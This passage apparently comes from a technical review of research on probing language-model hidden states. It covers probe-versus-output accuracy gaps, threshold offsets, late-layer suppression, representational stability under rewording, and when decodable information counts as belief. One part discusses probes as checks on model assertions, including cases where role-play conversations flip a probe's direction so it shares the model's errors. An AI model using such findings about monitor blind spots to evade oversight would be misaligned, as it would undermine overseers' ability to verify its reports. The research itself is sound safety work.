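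The probe might have been doing the addition itself, using the two numbers in the question. To check, Sun and colleagues trained probes to read the digits of the two numbers at layer 5, which they did with 88 to 100 percent accuracy. Probes for the sum became accurate only in much later layers. If they were adding, they should have succeeded as soon as the digits were available, so this is reasonable evidence that they weren't. However, digits that one probe can read separately may not be in a form that another probe can easily add. Sun and colleagues conclude only that the hidden state probably holds partial, noisy information about the sum, which the probe refines.

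The result also depended on the type of probe. A linear probe that predicted the digit as a single number failed at every layer, but one that placed the digits around a circle did as well as a small neural network. If the researchers had tried only the first, they would have concluded that the state did not contain the answer.

They also trained probes to detect when the model's answer was wrong. One probe correctly flagged 178 errors in the steps of word problems. When asked to redo the flagged steps, the model corrected at most 21 of these errors (11.8 percent).

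Multiple-choice questions don't require a model to come up with the right answer, since it is among the options. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) trained probes to predict the correct option and compared their accuracy with the model's. The table gives the model's accuracy and, after the slash, the probe's gain in percentage points.

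| Benchmark | What it tests | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | common misconceptions | 58.8 / +21.3 | 56.7 / +19.6 |
| BBQ-Age | age stereotypes | 83.2 / +9.3 | 59.9 / +29.3 |
| GSM8K | mathematics | 47.8 / +2.5 | 32.6 / +4.1 |
| MMLU STEM | science and technology | 65.2 / +0.2 | 54.7 / +0.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | school science | 90.9 / +0.0 | 85.0 / +0.2 |

There is almost no gap on the two science benchmarks. This fits Gekhman and colleagues' finding that the gap narrowed with P(True), which gives the model an answer to check. In both cases, the hidden state has a larger advantage when the model has to produce the answer itself.

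The large gaps may arise partly because the probe chose "undetermined" more often than Llama did, which doesn't require knowledge of the individual answers. That option is correct for about half the BBQ questions, because they don't give enough information. Llama chose it in only 13 to 27 percent of cases, while the probe chose it in 38 to 51 percent. The probe learned from labelled examples how often "undetermined" is correct, and the model had no such examples.

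Park and colleagues also changed the model's answers by editing its hidden states. They trained a second probe to predict the option the model was about to choose, then made the smallest change to the state that made this probe's scores match the first probe's. This method, KAPPA, raised Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 56.7 to 73.5 percent, close to the probe's 76.3. Another method, which adds the same vector to every state, reached only 62.3 percent, so a uniform correction cannot easily account for the whole gain. KAPPA's success shows that the model's output follows the edited directions. But KAPPA writes the first probe's answer into the state, and it could also have succeeded with answers from some other source.

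### A model that always answers YES

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) studied where a model's right answers disappear. The model reads some premises and a candidate conclusion, then answers YES or NO to whether the conclusion follows. The 1,200 items came from 30 logical structures, each written out in 20 subject areas. Half had a valid conclusion, and half had an invalid one that differed from the valid one by a single change in meaning, such as an added "not".

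Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, answered YES to all 1,200 items, with the options in either order. Its accuracy was therefore 50 percent. It was right about the 600 valid items only because it gave every item the same answer.

Villuri and colleagues trained a linear probe at layer 18 on 29 of the 30 structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. The probe had an AUC of 0.964.

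Some of the probe's success came from the plausibility of the conclusions. When the model read the conclusions without their premises, a probe still reached 0.817, and it reached 0.933 for conclusions changed by negation. Other invalid conclusions used the same words in different roles, so that "the application" passed its build in one version and "the module" did in the other. On a set of these role swaps, the probe reached 0.915 with the premises but only 0.592 without them. The hidden states therefore contain information about whether the conclusion follows as well as how likely it sounds.

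The researchers then examined the answer margin, defined here as the score for YES minus the score for NO. Computing it requires no probe or training. Its AUC was 0.887, not far below the probe's. But the model answers YES whenever the margin is above zero, and the margin was above zero for every item. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above that threshold, a distance Villuri and colleagues call the threshold offset.

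Requiring a higher margin for a YES answer corrects much of the problem. The researchers chose and tested a new threshold with the same rotation through the structures. It came out at about 2.93 and raised accuracy from 50 to 81.0 percent. For example, if a valid item has a margin of 3.6 and an invalid one 2.4 (invented values), the model answers YES to both, but the new threshold changes the second answer to NO. Assigning YES to the half of the items with the highest margins worked equally well. That method requires no labelled examples, but it does require knowing that half the conclusions are valid.

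Giving the model four worked examples in the prompt had much the same effect. The offset fell from 4.64 standard deviations to 0.01, and accuracy rose to about 81 percent, while the ranking of the items changed much less. When the model reasoned at length before answering, its accuracy reached 90.2 percent. The new threshold can't explain that improvement, and the reasoning may have added computation.

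The model already had an offset of 2.6 standard deviations before it was trained to give answers that people like, so the offset did not result from that training.

### Ninety ways to ask

To see whether offsets explain errors more generally, Villuri and colleagues tested five models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on prompts that differed in phrasing, answer labels and option order. Across the 90 combinations of model and prompt that used meaningful words such as YES and NO as labels, accuracy fell steadily as the offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. When the offset exceeded about two standard deviations, accuracy was near chance for every model.

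For each model, the AUC of the margin varied two to eight times less across prompts than accuracy did, which suggests that the strong correlation did not arise mainly because prompts with large offsets also had worse rankings. For Qwen3-4B, fitting a threshold for each prompt reduced the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts from 10.7 to 2.2 percentage points. Most of the difference between good and bad prompts for that model therefore came from where the margins lay relative to zero.

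However, the threshold must be refitted for each prompt. When a threshold fitted on one phrasing was applied to another, accuracy was 77 to 83 percent if the phrasings had similar offsets, and 63 to 75 percent if their offsets differed by two standard deviations. The correction also requires many questions to compare, because a margin of 3.1 on one question under a new wording does not show whether the answer should be YES or NO unless the margins of other questions under that wording are known.

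In the other 30 combinations, the labels were arbitrary letters, for example "B" if the conclusion follows and "A" if it does not. With one order of the options, Qwen3-4B's margin had an AUC of 0.03, meaning that it separated valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly but in the wrong direction. Moving the threshold in such a case leaves accuracy near 50 percent. Villuri and colleagues attribute the reversal to the model's failure to connect the verdict with the letters for it.

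Larger models did not have the same problem with meaningful labels, as the table shows.

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the written answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when restricted to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the answer margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

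The 8B model's written answers were worse than the 4B model's because in 113 of the 1,200 cases they contained neither YES nor NO. The right answer could usually be read from the scores, but someone reading only the written answer would not have seen it.

The 4B model gave 82 wrong answers, and the probe was right on 52 of those (63.4 percent). The probe was right on 95.0 percent of all items, so it made about 60 errors in total. The model was also wrong on 30 of these and right on the other 30 or so. Replacing the model's answers with the probe's would therefore correct 52 errors and introduce about 30. Their overall accuracy differs by less than two percentage points, but their answers differ on about 80 items.

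### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues propose that anyone who finds uninformative answers should also measure the AUC of the answer margin and the AUC of a probe. Together, these measurements distinguish three regimes.

| Regime | Answer margin | Probe | What can recover the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | high AUC | high AUC | a different threshold |
| Concealed | AUC near 0.5 | high AUC | access to hidden states |
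| Absent | low AUC | low AUC | nothing the test can find |

The reasoning behind the table is that the last hidden state determines the margin, and the margin's sign determines whether the model answers YES or NO. Each step can discard information about the right answer but cannot add any. In the miscalibrated regime, most of the loss occurs when the margin is reduced to its sign. In the concealed regime, the output layer combines the numbers in the state in a way that misses this information, like the weights that gave Hamburg in the earlier two-number example.

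The 0.6B model is mainly miscalibrated, though its output layer also fails to use a little of the information in its hidden states. The output layer's own direction separated valid from invalid conclusions 75 percent as well as the best probe direction did. In the 4B model, the two directions separated them equally well.

A second task tested whether the method would find hidden answers where there were none. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and follows a list of moves, such as three units left and two up. The model is asked whether a proposed final position is correct. Every wrong position was the true endpoint of some other path, so detecting a wrong answer required following the moves. A probe given only the proposed positions scored 0.500.

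The 0.6B model again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so there was almost nothing to recover. On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704, the largest gap between them in the study. This gap weakens the claim that most hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. The probe's AUC was 0.204 above chance and the margin's was 0.087 above, so less than half of the probe's advantage over guessing was available without internal access, compared with more than 80 percent on the logic task.

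"Absent" means only that a linear probe found nothing. The wrong kind of probe can miss information that is present, as one did in the arithmetic study.

Early in training, while the output layer is still developing, a model may be more likely to answer wrongly even when its hidden state contains the information needed to answer correctly. In *Learning to Read Out*, an early version of Pythia-1B preferred "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", but applying the output layer from the end of training to the same hidden state produced a preference for "are". Probes could detect whether the subject was singular or plural before the model's own outputs reflected this. In small models, raising the learning rate of the output layer alone closed this gap sooner, with little effect on the models' final quality.

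That looks like a problem with the direction in which the output layer reads the state, but an offset might explain part of it. The researchers counted an answer as correct if the right verb scored higher than the wrong one. By this measure, a model that always favoured "is" would score 50 percent on a balanced test, even if its preference for "is" was reliably weaker after plural subjects. The AUC of the margin between the two verbs' scores would distinguish an offset from a problem with the direction.

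### Suppression in the last layers

Experiments on counting letters suggest that models can also lose a correct answer in their later layers. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models how often a letter occurs in a word. The correct count was always 1, 2 or 3, so guessing would be right about 33 percent of the time, and the models did little better. Yet probes trained on other words could recover the correct count from early and middle layers.

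Datta and colleagues then ran the models on pairs of prompts with different answers and copied parts of the computation from one into the other, to see which parts raised or lowered the score of the correct count. Feed-forward blocks in the last two layers, and sometimes attention in the final layer, lowered it. They conclude that these components suppress the right answer in favour of a more probable wrong one. The result resembles Venkatesh's finding with repeated apples, where a late feed-forward block changed the leading number.

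Suppression and a threshold offset could be two descriptions of the same failure. The Gemma and Qwen models gave the same count, usually 1, to almost every question, much as the 0.6B model always answered YES. A late component that raised the score of "1" by a similar amount for every word would produce this pattern. It would suppress the correct count's score relative to that of "1" whenever the correct count was not 1, and subtracting a constant from the score of "1" would correct for it, as with a threshold offset.

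The Llama models, by contrast, spread their answers almost evenly over 1, 2 and 3, and still did little better than chance. They had hardly any constant preference for one count, so removing it can't fix their errors. Finding out whether their output scores still contained the right count would require checking, for example, whether "3" scored higher relative to the other counts for words with three occurrences of the letter than for other words. If it did not, the Llama models would be a case of concealment.

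### How much of the gap needs internal access

On the logic task, the probe found very little beyond what the margin between the YES and NO scores already showed. The probe's AUC exceeded the margin's by 0.076 in the 0.6B model, 0.010 in the 4B model and 0.008 in the 8B model, and the last two differences are only just distinguishable from zero. Given enough items to set a threshold, someone could recover nearly everything the probe found from the YES and NO scores, but nothing from the 0.6B model's written answers alone.

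This result doesn't carry over directly to the questions about facts. K compares answers to the same question, so adding a constant to every candidate's score doesn't change it. A threshold offset therefore can't explain the 40 percent gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, though a preference for particular answers could explain some of it. If Gemma gives BMW a high score in questions about many kinds of vehicle, subtracting its usual score for BMW might move Volvo up the ranking, but none of the three external methods makes that correction.

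The comparison was also uneven because the probe learned from 2,000 labelled examples for each model, while the external methods had no training. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap with a similar imbalance. Its probes identified what kind of tool a request needs with 92.5 to 94.8 percent accuracy, and the models did substantially worse when asked to classify the requests in words, but the probes had 1,600 training examples and the prompts contained four. A fairer test would train one classifier on hidden states and another on output scores, using the same examples for both. The gap in factual knowledge might then shrink, though a better probe could also widen it.

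Even an equally trained probe may succeed for reasons unrelated to hidden knowledge. Villuri and colleagues asked models to write their own conclusions and trained a classifier on ten visible features of the text, such as its length and whether it looked complete. For the 4B model, this classifier had an AUC of 0.947 on new material, compared with 0.818 for a probe on the hidden states. Wrong answers were often fragments, so the classifier could identify them by their appearance. When the researchers used overlap with expected keywords as a rough measure of correctness, probes appeared to work well partly because they had learned the same surface features. Gekhman and colleagues' design is less exposed to this problem because it compares short names given in answer to the same question, and wrong company names look much like right ones.

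A probe may also pick up how hard a question is for models in general. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) could usually predict whether a model would answer correctly about as well from another model's hidden states as from its own. The exception was factual questions where the models' results differed, on which the model's own hidden states gave an advantage of about 5 percent. This finding matters for whether the information counts as the model's own belief, but difficulty alone can't explain a ranking of several answers to the same question.

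The evidence so far suggests that how much probes add to output scores depends on the task. For judging a proposed conclusion, output scores are nearly enough, but on the short maze paths and in recalling obscure facts, probes recovered a good deal that the tested output scores did not. All these figures come from models small enough for researchers to run themselves, mostly with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The gap tended to be smaller in the larger models. On TruthfulQA, for example, Park and colleagues' probe beat Qwen3-4B by 22.2 percentage points and Qwen3-14B by 14.2.

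Questions whose right answer never appears in 1,000 samples remain the hardest to handle using only the model's outputs. Moving a threshold doesn't help when the right answer isn't among the candidates, and neither does a probe, because it can only score the answers it is given. Once someone supplies the right answer, asking the model whether it is true recovers part of what the probe finds, as P(True) did when it gave Volvo Buses the same score as BMW Group.

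## Whether hidden states are steadier than outputs when the wording changes

Most of the evidence that probes can recover answers a model fails to give comes from questions worded in only one way. Representation safety also requires the hidden state to stay correct when the wording changes. The usual argument for testing safety on the hidden state assumes that the state stays the same when the answer changes. Experiments support this assumption for some changes of wording, but under others the state and the answer both deteriorate.

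### Keeping the old probe or training a new one

A researcher who has trained a probe on one wording can test another wording by applying the same probe (a fixed probe) or by training a new one on labelled examples in the new wording (a refitted probe).

When the wording changes, a fixed probe and a refitted probe can give completely different results. Suppose a hidden state has two entries. Under wording A, the first entry is positive for true statements and negative for false ones, while the second is noise. Under wording B, the two entries swap roles. A probe with weights (1, 0) has an AUC of 1 under wording A and about 0.5 under wording B. Refitting the probe under wording B gives weights (0, 1) and an AUC of 1, so the information is still there but in a different direction.

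*The Confidence Manifold* gives a real example, though the change is in the dataset rather than the wording. A probe trained on Qwen2-7B's hidden states for TruthfulQA had an AUC of 0.24 on HaluEval, whose items combine a question, a passage and an answer. A probe trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.98. The directions that separated correct from incorrect answers in the two datasets were almost at right angles.

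Representation safety requires a fixed probe, because the researcher has to choose the readout before testing. If the probe keeps working when the wording changes, that is good evidence that the state is steady. If it fails, either the information is gone or the probe is reading the wrong direction in the state. A refitted probe can rule out the second explanation if it fails too, which suggests that the information has become harder to recover. If the refitted probe works, that shows only that the information is still somewhere in the state.

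### Typos, translations and Yoda's word order

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, refitted their probes for every change they made to the text. They tested ten OLMo, Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The probes classified statements as true or false, or answers as correct or incorrect. The simplest of the four datasets, True-False, contains plain statements about topics such as cities and animals. The table lists the changes and their effects on a small neural-network probe for Llama 3.1 8B.

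| Change | What it did to the text | Effect on True-False |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | one to five random character errors | AUC fell as the text became less predictable |
| Punctuation noise | a stray mark every 5 to 25 characters | AUC fell as the text became less predictable |
| Yoda order | clauses rearranged, as in "Much to learn, you still have" | AUC fell as the text became less predictable |
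| Translation | machine translation into French or Spanish | AUC fell more sharply, though predictability barely changed |
| Negation | true statements became false and false ones true | almost none |

The researchers chose the probe's layer using the unaltered text, then trained and tested a new probe on each altered version. They also trained linear probes in the same way. For the output, they used P(True), with six worked examples in the prompt.

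The researchers measured how unusual each text was by its perplexity, which is high when the model gives low probabilities to the tokens that actually occur. For a text of N tokens, it is exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(token | earlier tokens)). A model that gives every token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. For each model, dataset and method, they fitted a line relating AUC to average perplexity. A more negative slope means the method's AUC falls faster as perplexity rises.

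On unaltered True-False statements, P(True) and both kinds of probe had an AUC of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B. The slope was −0.64 for P(True) and −0.43 and −0.46 for the probes. This favours the hidden state only slightly, since the standard errors are 0.07 to 0.09. The probes also had the advantage of being retrained on the altered text.

The comparison is reversed in the largest Llama model. The table gives the slope for the neural-network probe, then the slope for P(True), separated by a slash.

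| Model | True-False | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.45 / −0.71 | −0.75 / −1.29 | −0.73 / −0.79 | −1.30 / −1.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 / −0.64 | −0.46 / −1.25 | −0.77 / −0.78 | −1.76 / −1.95 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 / −0.37 | −2.22 / −1.36 | −1.77 / −0.73 | −5.30 / −0.92 |

In the two smaller models, P(True) declines at least as fast as the probe on every dataset. In the 70B model, the probe declines faster on all four. P(True) becomes somewhat steadier on True-False as the models get larger, but not on TruthfulQA.

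The slopes are hard to compare between models. Haller and colleagues call them standardised, but some are below −1, which is impossible for a fully standardised slope with one predictor, so they must be on a different scale. Also, if perplexity varies less across the altered texts for a larger model, the same fall in AUC produces a steeper slope. Neither problem affects comparisons of the probe with P(True) within one model, because both use the same perplexities.

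The choice of layers is a more serious problem. For all but the smallest model, the researchers tried layers 16, 20, 24 and 28, the eighth from last and the last. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, so they tested nothing between layer 28 and the eighth from last. In *The Confidence Manifold*, the best layers in models of 1 to 14 billion parameters were 46 to 75 percent of the way through, which would be roughly layers 37 to 60 in the 70B model. The 70B probe had an AUC of 0.98 on unaltered text, but a probe on a middle layer might have held up better on altered text.

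Across all ten models, neither P(True) nor the neural-network probe is clearly steadier. On True-False, P(True) has the steeper slope in six models and the probe in four, and several of the differences are tiny. A flat slope can also mean that a method performed poorly from the start. Haller and colleagues left Llama 3.2 1B out of their comparison of model sizes because its AUC was only 0.59 on unaltered text, which left it little room to fall.

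They also repeated the analysis on only the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in the standard test. AUC was higher on these questions but fell at least as quickly (a slope of −0.67, compared with −0.53 on the full set), so the hidden states were no steadier when the model had answered the usual wording correctly.

Haller and colleagues conclude that unstable representations probably play a large part in unstable benchmark results. That is reasonable for the changes they tested, but some of those changes don't produce the nearby cases that matter for safety. People often make typos, but hardly anyone puts a stray punctuation mark after every five characters. The researchers acknowledge this and say they left out ordinary paraphrases because it is hard to generate ones that are both faithful and unusual enough.

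### How far the state moves

In *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models from the Qwen, OLMo, Gemma and Llama families on paraphrases and on changes of format, context and language. Their benchmark has 4,411 items (2,592 facts and 1,819 mathematics problems), with 76,766 queries in total. Human reviewers checked that the rewritten questions kept the same answers.

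They measured how far the hidden state moved, without training a probe to recognise right answers. They used the state at the last token of the question, just before the model begins to answer. For each item, they averaged the states for all queries of one kind, such as paraphrases, and compared this average with the state for the original question.

Much of the movement has nothing to do with the particular item. Asking in French, for example, may shift the states for all questions in a similar way. The researchers estimated this shared change from other items, allowing the whole set of states to shift, rotate and grow or shrink together, and then removed it. They divided the distance that remained by the typical distance between two different items of the same kind, such as two people's native languages. They took the median of this ratio over the kinds of change and averaged it over the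 last quarter of the layers. If the result is D, the item's latent state stability is

LSS = 1 / (1 + D).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that translation moves most states by (10, 0) but moves the state for one question by (10, 3). Subtracting the shared shift leaves a distance of 3. If the states for different questions of that kind are typically 6 apart, D is 0.5 and LSS is about 0.67. An LSS of 0.5 means that the remaining distance equals the typical distance between two different facts.

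Hidden states move a lot by this measure. The average LSS for facts ranged from 0.302 in OLMo-2-1B to 0.638 in the Llama 70B model. For Qwen2.5-7B it was 0.407, and an item with that score has moved about one and a half times the typical distance between two facts. It is hard to call these states steady, although such movement does not necessarily change the answer a readout gives.

Answers tended to be steadier when hidden states moved less. Shi and colleagues took the questions that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered correctly in their original form. For each kind of change, they calculated LSS from the other kinds and then measured accuracy on the one left out. Accuracy was 83.8 percent for items with high LSS and 66.3 percent for items with low LSS. Even so, the model got about a sixth of the high-LSS items wrong after the change and about two-thirds of the low-LSS items right.

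LSS added little predictive information beyond the model's outputs. For Qwen2.5-7B, a predictor that used only output features had an AUC of 0.715 for identifying which answers would fail after a change. Adding LSS raised this to 0.717. Also adding a companion measure, which tracks whether facts of the same kind keep their relative distances, raised it to 0.733. This overlap between hidden-state and output measures suggests that states did not often stay steady while answers flipped.

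High stability also does not mean an answer is right. Gemma-3-1B got only 2.2 percent of the mathematics problems right, but its average LSS on them was 0.684, higher than that of Qwen2.5-32B, which got 75.6 percent right. A state can be stable because it consistently encodes the wrong answer, or because it encodes nothing useful about the answer.

The Llama 70B model's probes deteriorated fastest in Haller and colleagues' study, but Shi and colleagues found that it had the steadiest states for facts of their 16 models. These results seem to conflict, but both could be right because the studies changed the text differently and measured different properties. The ranking of models by LSS is also fragile. Shi and colleagues first map the states from different layers into a common space, and when they used the raw states instead, the new ranking correlated at only 0.47 with the original.

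Averaging the states for each kind of change creates another problem for testing safety. If nine paraphrases leave the state near its original position and the tenth moves it far away, the average may barely change, but the strict condition requires the answer to be right under all ten. In Qwen2.5-7B, 21.7 percent of the largest state movements for individual queries were not among the largest movements of the averages.

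### Shared shifts and item-specific drift

The shared change that Shi and colleagues removed accounted for 93.2 to 95.8 percent of the squared distance that hidden states moved, and the rest was specific to individual items. Most of the movement therefore keeps the states for different facts in much the same positions relative to one another. The shared shift can still cause errors, since it may push many answer margins in the same direction and create a threshold offset like the one that made Qwen3-0.6B answer YES to everything.

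Refitting a probe can correct for a shift shared across questions, but it is less likely to help if rewording moves the state for a question about Berlin towards the states for questions about Hamburg. The item-specific part of the shift was small, but it helped predict which answers would change, raising a predictor's AUC by 0.012. The gain was only about 0.001 when the researchers removed the shared change estimated for the wrong kind of rewording.

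Shi and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the state at the last token of the question controls the answer. They ran a changed version of a question and, at one layer, replaced this state with the one from the original wording. As a control, they substituted the state from a different question of the same kind. In each case, they checked whether the model gave the right answer to the question it was given.

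| Depth in the model | State from the same question | State from a different question |
|---|---|---|
| 40–50% | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| 50–75% | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Final quarter | 0.87 | 0.07 |

Halfway through the model, the source question of the replacement state made almost no difference. In the final quarter, the state from the same question led to the right answer 87 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for the control. Part of this gap is automatic, because copying the last hidden state also copies the scores for the first token of the answer.

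The experiment shows that late states and answers are closely connected, but it does not show that the state has lost the right answer whenever the model gives a wrong one. Suppose that under a new wording a probe can still find Berlin in the state, but the model scores Hamburg slightly higher. Patching in the state from the original wording would change the answer to Berlin, just as it would if the new wording had erased Berlin from the state. To distinguish these cases, a researcher would have to probe the state before replacing it.

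### Two fixed probes with opposite results

Fixed probes have produced both encouraging and alarming results. *The Confidence Manifold* reports a probe that still worked when answers were reworded. The researchers trained it on Qwen2-7B's hidden states for the original answers, then tested it on answers to other questions, with openings such as "To be precise" added. Its AUC fell from 0.998 to 0.926.

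Rewording probably caused little of that drop, because the 0.998 comes from the examples used to train the probe. A probe for the same model has an AUC of about 0.94 on new questions with no rewording, so the openings may have lowered the AUC by only around 0.01. But the questions themselves kept their wording, so the experiment provides little evidence about questions that users phrase for themselves.

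In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) trained two variants of each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, one on correct answers and one on plausible but incorrect answers. A probe was then used to identify which variant had produced a given hidden state. Its AUC was at least 0.9997 on the original questions, but fell to 0.52 to 0.59, close to chance, after Zolfaghari replaced words, changed the sentence structure, or translated the questions into another language and back.

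These probes distinguished two versions of a model, whereas the Qwen2-7B probe in the first study distinguished correct from incorrect answers within one model. Fine-tuning can leave traces unrelated to truth. When Zolfaghari trained two variants on random data unrelated to honesty, probes could still tell them apart almost perfectly. The direction separating those two was mostly different from the one separating the honest and dishonest variants, so such traces may not explain the whole result. But the collapse is not direct evidence that rewording erases the right answer from a model's states.

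Another result in the same study makes it hard to accept Zolfaghari's conclusion that the direction depends heavily on the phrasing of the training questions. Without retraining, the probes had an AUC of 0.91 to 1.00 on MMLU questions about subjects such as physics and philosophy. These questions share far less wording with the training questions than paraphrases do. On the paraphrased questions, the AUC was about the same whether the rewording replaced a few words or translated the whole question into another language and back. Something besides the phrasing may have differed between the original and paraphrase tests.

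The medical study by Mishra and colleagues is a better guide to natural rewording. Its probes lost a moderate amount of AUC, about 0.10, when the style changed, but they were not very accurate even before the change.

A fixed probe's performance can drop more when the model supplies the answer. On multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, *The Confidence Manifold* reports an AUC of 0.957 when the researchers supplied the answers, but 0.688 when they applied the same method to answers that Qwen2-7B had chosen. The second case applies to anyone who uses a probe to check a model's assertions.

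### The same question later in a conversation

The conversation around a question can also change while the question's wording stays the same. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They gave the model yes/no questions with each answer and trained a probe to separate factual answers from non-factual ones.

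When the researchers told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers, their initial probe scored non-factual answers to new questions above factual ones. The probe may have learned to detect which answer the model was supposed to give, which is usually the factual one. The researchers therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, so that the probe would have to use a direction that worked with and without the prompt.

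They then inserted scripted conversations before the questions. In one, the model discussed its own consciousness. In the other, it described the spiritual power of chakras and ended by calling itself a god. For each question, they subtracted the probe's score for the non-factual answer from its score for the factual one. The difference stayed positive throughout for general science questions, but became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation, meaning the probe scored the non-factual answers higher.

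The model's answers changed in the same way. The table shows how often they were correct.

| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General science | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The chakra questions are clearer evidence than the questions about machine consciousness, because people disagree about the right answers to some of the latter. A probe of the hidden state would be a poor check on the model's answers about chakras, because it tends to make the same errors.

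A probe refitted on chakra questions after the conversation might still separate the answers, since a reversed direction can carry as much information as the original. Lampinen and colleagues did not try this. Even if such a probe worked, it would not give a single readout for the whole conversation, because the general questions kept their original direction.

The changes could also reverse quickly. When the conversation was an argument between two copies of the model, the probe's scores swung back and forth with the side the model was taking. Explicitly fictional stories had much less effect. The researchers take this as a sign that the model is playing a role, not changing its beliefs. The effect was weaker in the 12B model and almost absent in the 4B model, so it may grow with model size.

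The hidden state at the end of a long role-play counts as a nearby case only if safety covers changes of context as well as wording. If a user is already deep in a role-play, however, that state is the actual case, and the nearby cases are other questions she might ask at that point. A probe that works in an empty chat could then be wrong about the whole topic she is asking about.

### Unfamiliar statements

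In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models on true statements about cities, medical treatments and word meanings, while changing which other statements the models should treat as true. The statements they added were either fictional but familiar, such as one placing the city of Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean, or synthetic, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates".

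In the output test, the researchers put 100 such statements in the prompt and asked the model whether a real statement was true, false or neither. They counted a retraction when a model accepted a true statement without the added statements but not with them. If a model accepts 800 true statements at first and no longer accepts 440 of them, its retraction rate is 0.55. Rates above 0.5 were common, and synthetic statements generally caused more retractions than fictional ones.

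The researchers ran a matching test on hidden states by labelling the added statements as true and retraining a probe. This test cannot show whether hidden states are steadier than outputs, because it changed only the probe's training labels and left the states for the real statements the same. Every retraction therefore came from the readout. In the output test, the extra text could also change the states. If the probe produced fewer retractions than the prompts did, the reason could be that the prompts changed more.

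Familiarity may still help explain when truth judgments become unstable. Haller and colleagues found that true and false statements became harder to separate as altered text grew less predictable, and Dies and colleagues found that invented names destabilized models' truth judgments more than famous fictional names did. But familiar topics were not always more stable in Haller and colleagues' study. High school US history had a lower perplexity than electrical engineering (6.3 versus 19.3), yet its probe's AUC fell more steeply (a slope of −1.80 versus −0.20). However, the engineering probe's AUC started at 0.64, compared with 0.81 for history, so it had less room to fall.

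### When only one of them changes

Negation gives the clearest support for the claim that hidden states are steadier than outputs. In Llama 3.1 8B, it had almost no effect on refitted probes but noticeably lowered the AUC of P(True), which is based on the model's output. Because the researchers refitted the probes, this supports only the weaker claim that the states still separate true statements from false ones. Haller and colleagues note that earlier fixed probes had failed on negated statements, and they attribute this failure to the probes rather than the states.

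The reverse also happens. Under some of Shi and colleagues' changes, accuracy barely moved although the states drifted noticeably.

Translation tends to affect both hidden states and outputs. It lowered the AUC of refitted probes in Haller and colleagues' study, and in Shi and colleagues' study it caused large drops in accuracy and large item-specific drift. One question concerned the Acolman Municipality, which is in Mexico. When the context or language changed, one model's answer changed to Pakistan, and its hidden state moved towards the states for questions whose answer is Pakistan. The researchers chose this example after seeing the error, so it does not show how common the pattern is.

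The claim that the hidden state stays steady while the answer changes is therefore most plausible when a new wording shifts the states for many questions together, because such a shift can preserve the differences between right and wrong answers. Recovering those differences may still require labelled examples in the new wording. The claim is least plausible when the rewording moves one question's state towards a competing answer, when the text is badly garbled, or when a conversation reverses how the model represents its topic.

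None of these studies reports how often a fixed probe is right about a natural paraphrase that the model answers wrongly. Overall accuracy does not determine that figure. If a probe is right on 90 percent of wordings and the model on 80 percent, the probe could be right and the model wrong on 10 to 20 percent of wordings. To find the actual share, a researcher would have to record both results for every wording, as Venkatesh did in his small experiment with ten apples.

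## When information in a hidden state counts as the model's belief

Suppose the probe returned Berlin for every wording, even when the model printed Hamburg. Representation safety would still be in doubt. Safety is a condition on beliefs, so the probe's consistency matters only if the probe reads something the model believes.

Saying that a hidden state contains the right answer can mean any of four things. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

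| Claim | What it means if the answer is Berlin |
|---|---|
| Decodable | Some readout can recover Berlin from the hidden state |
| Learned | The readout succeeds because of what this model learned in training |
| Used | The model's later computations depend on this information |
| Reportable | The model can tell a user that its hidden state contains this information |

A high AUC on new questions establishes only that the answer is decodable. Each of the other claims needs its own evidence.

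### When the probe works out the answer

Suppose a model reads "3 + 5 =" and its hidden state has 3 in one entry and 5 in another. A linear probe with weights (1, 1) on those entries returns 8. The probe will be right for every sum, under every wording that leaves the two numbers in those entries, even if the model never adds them.

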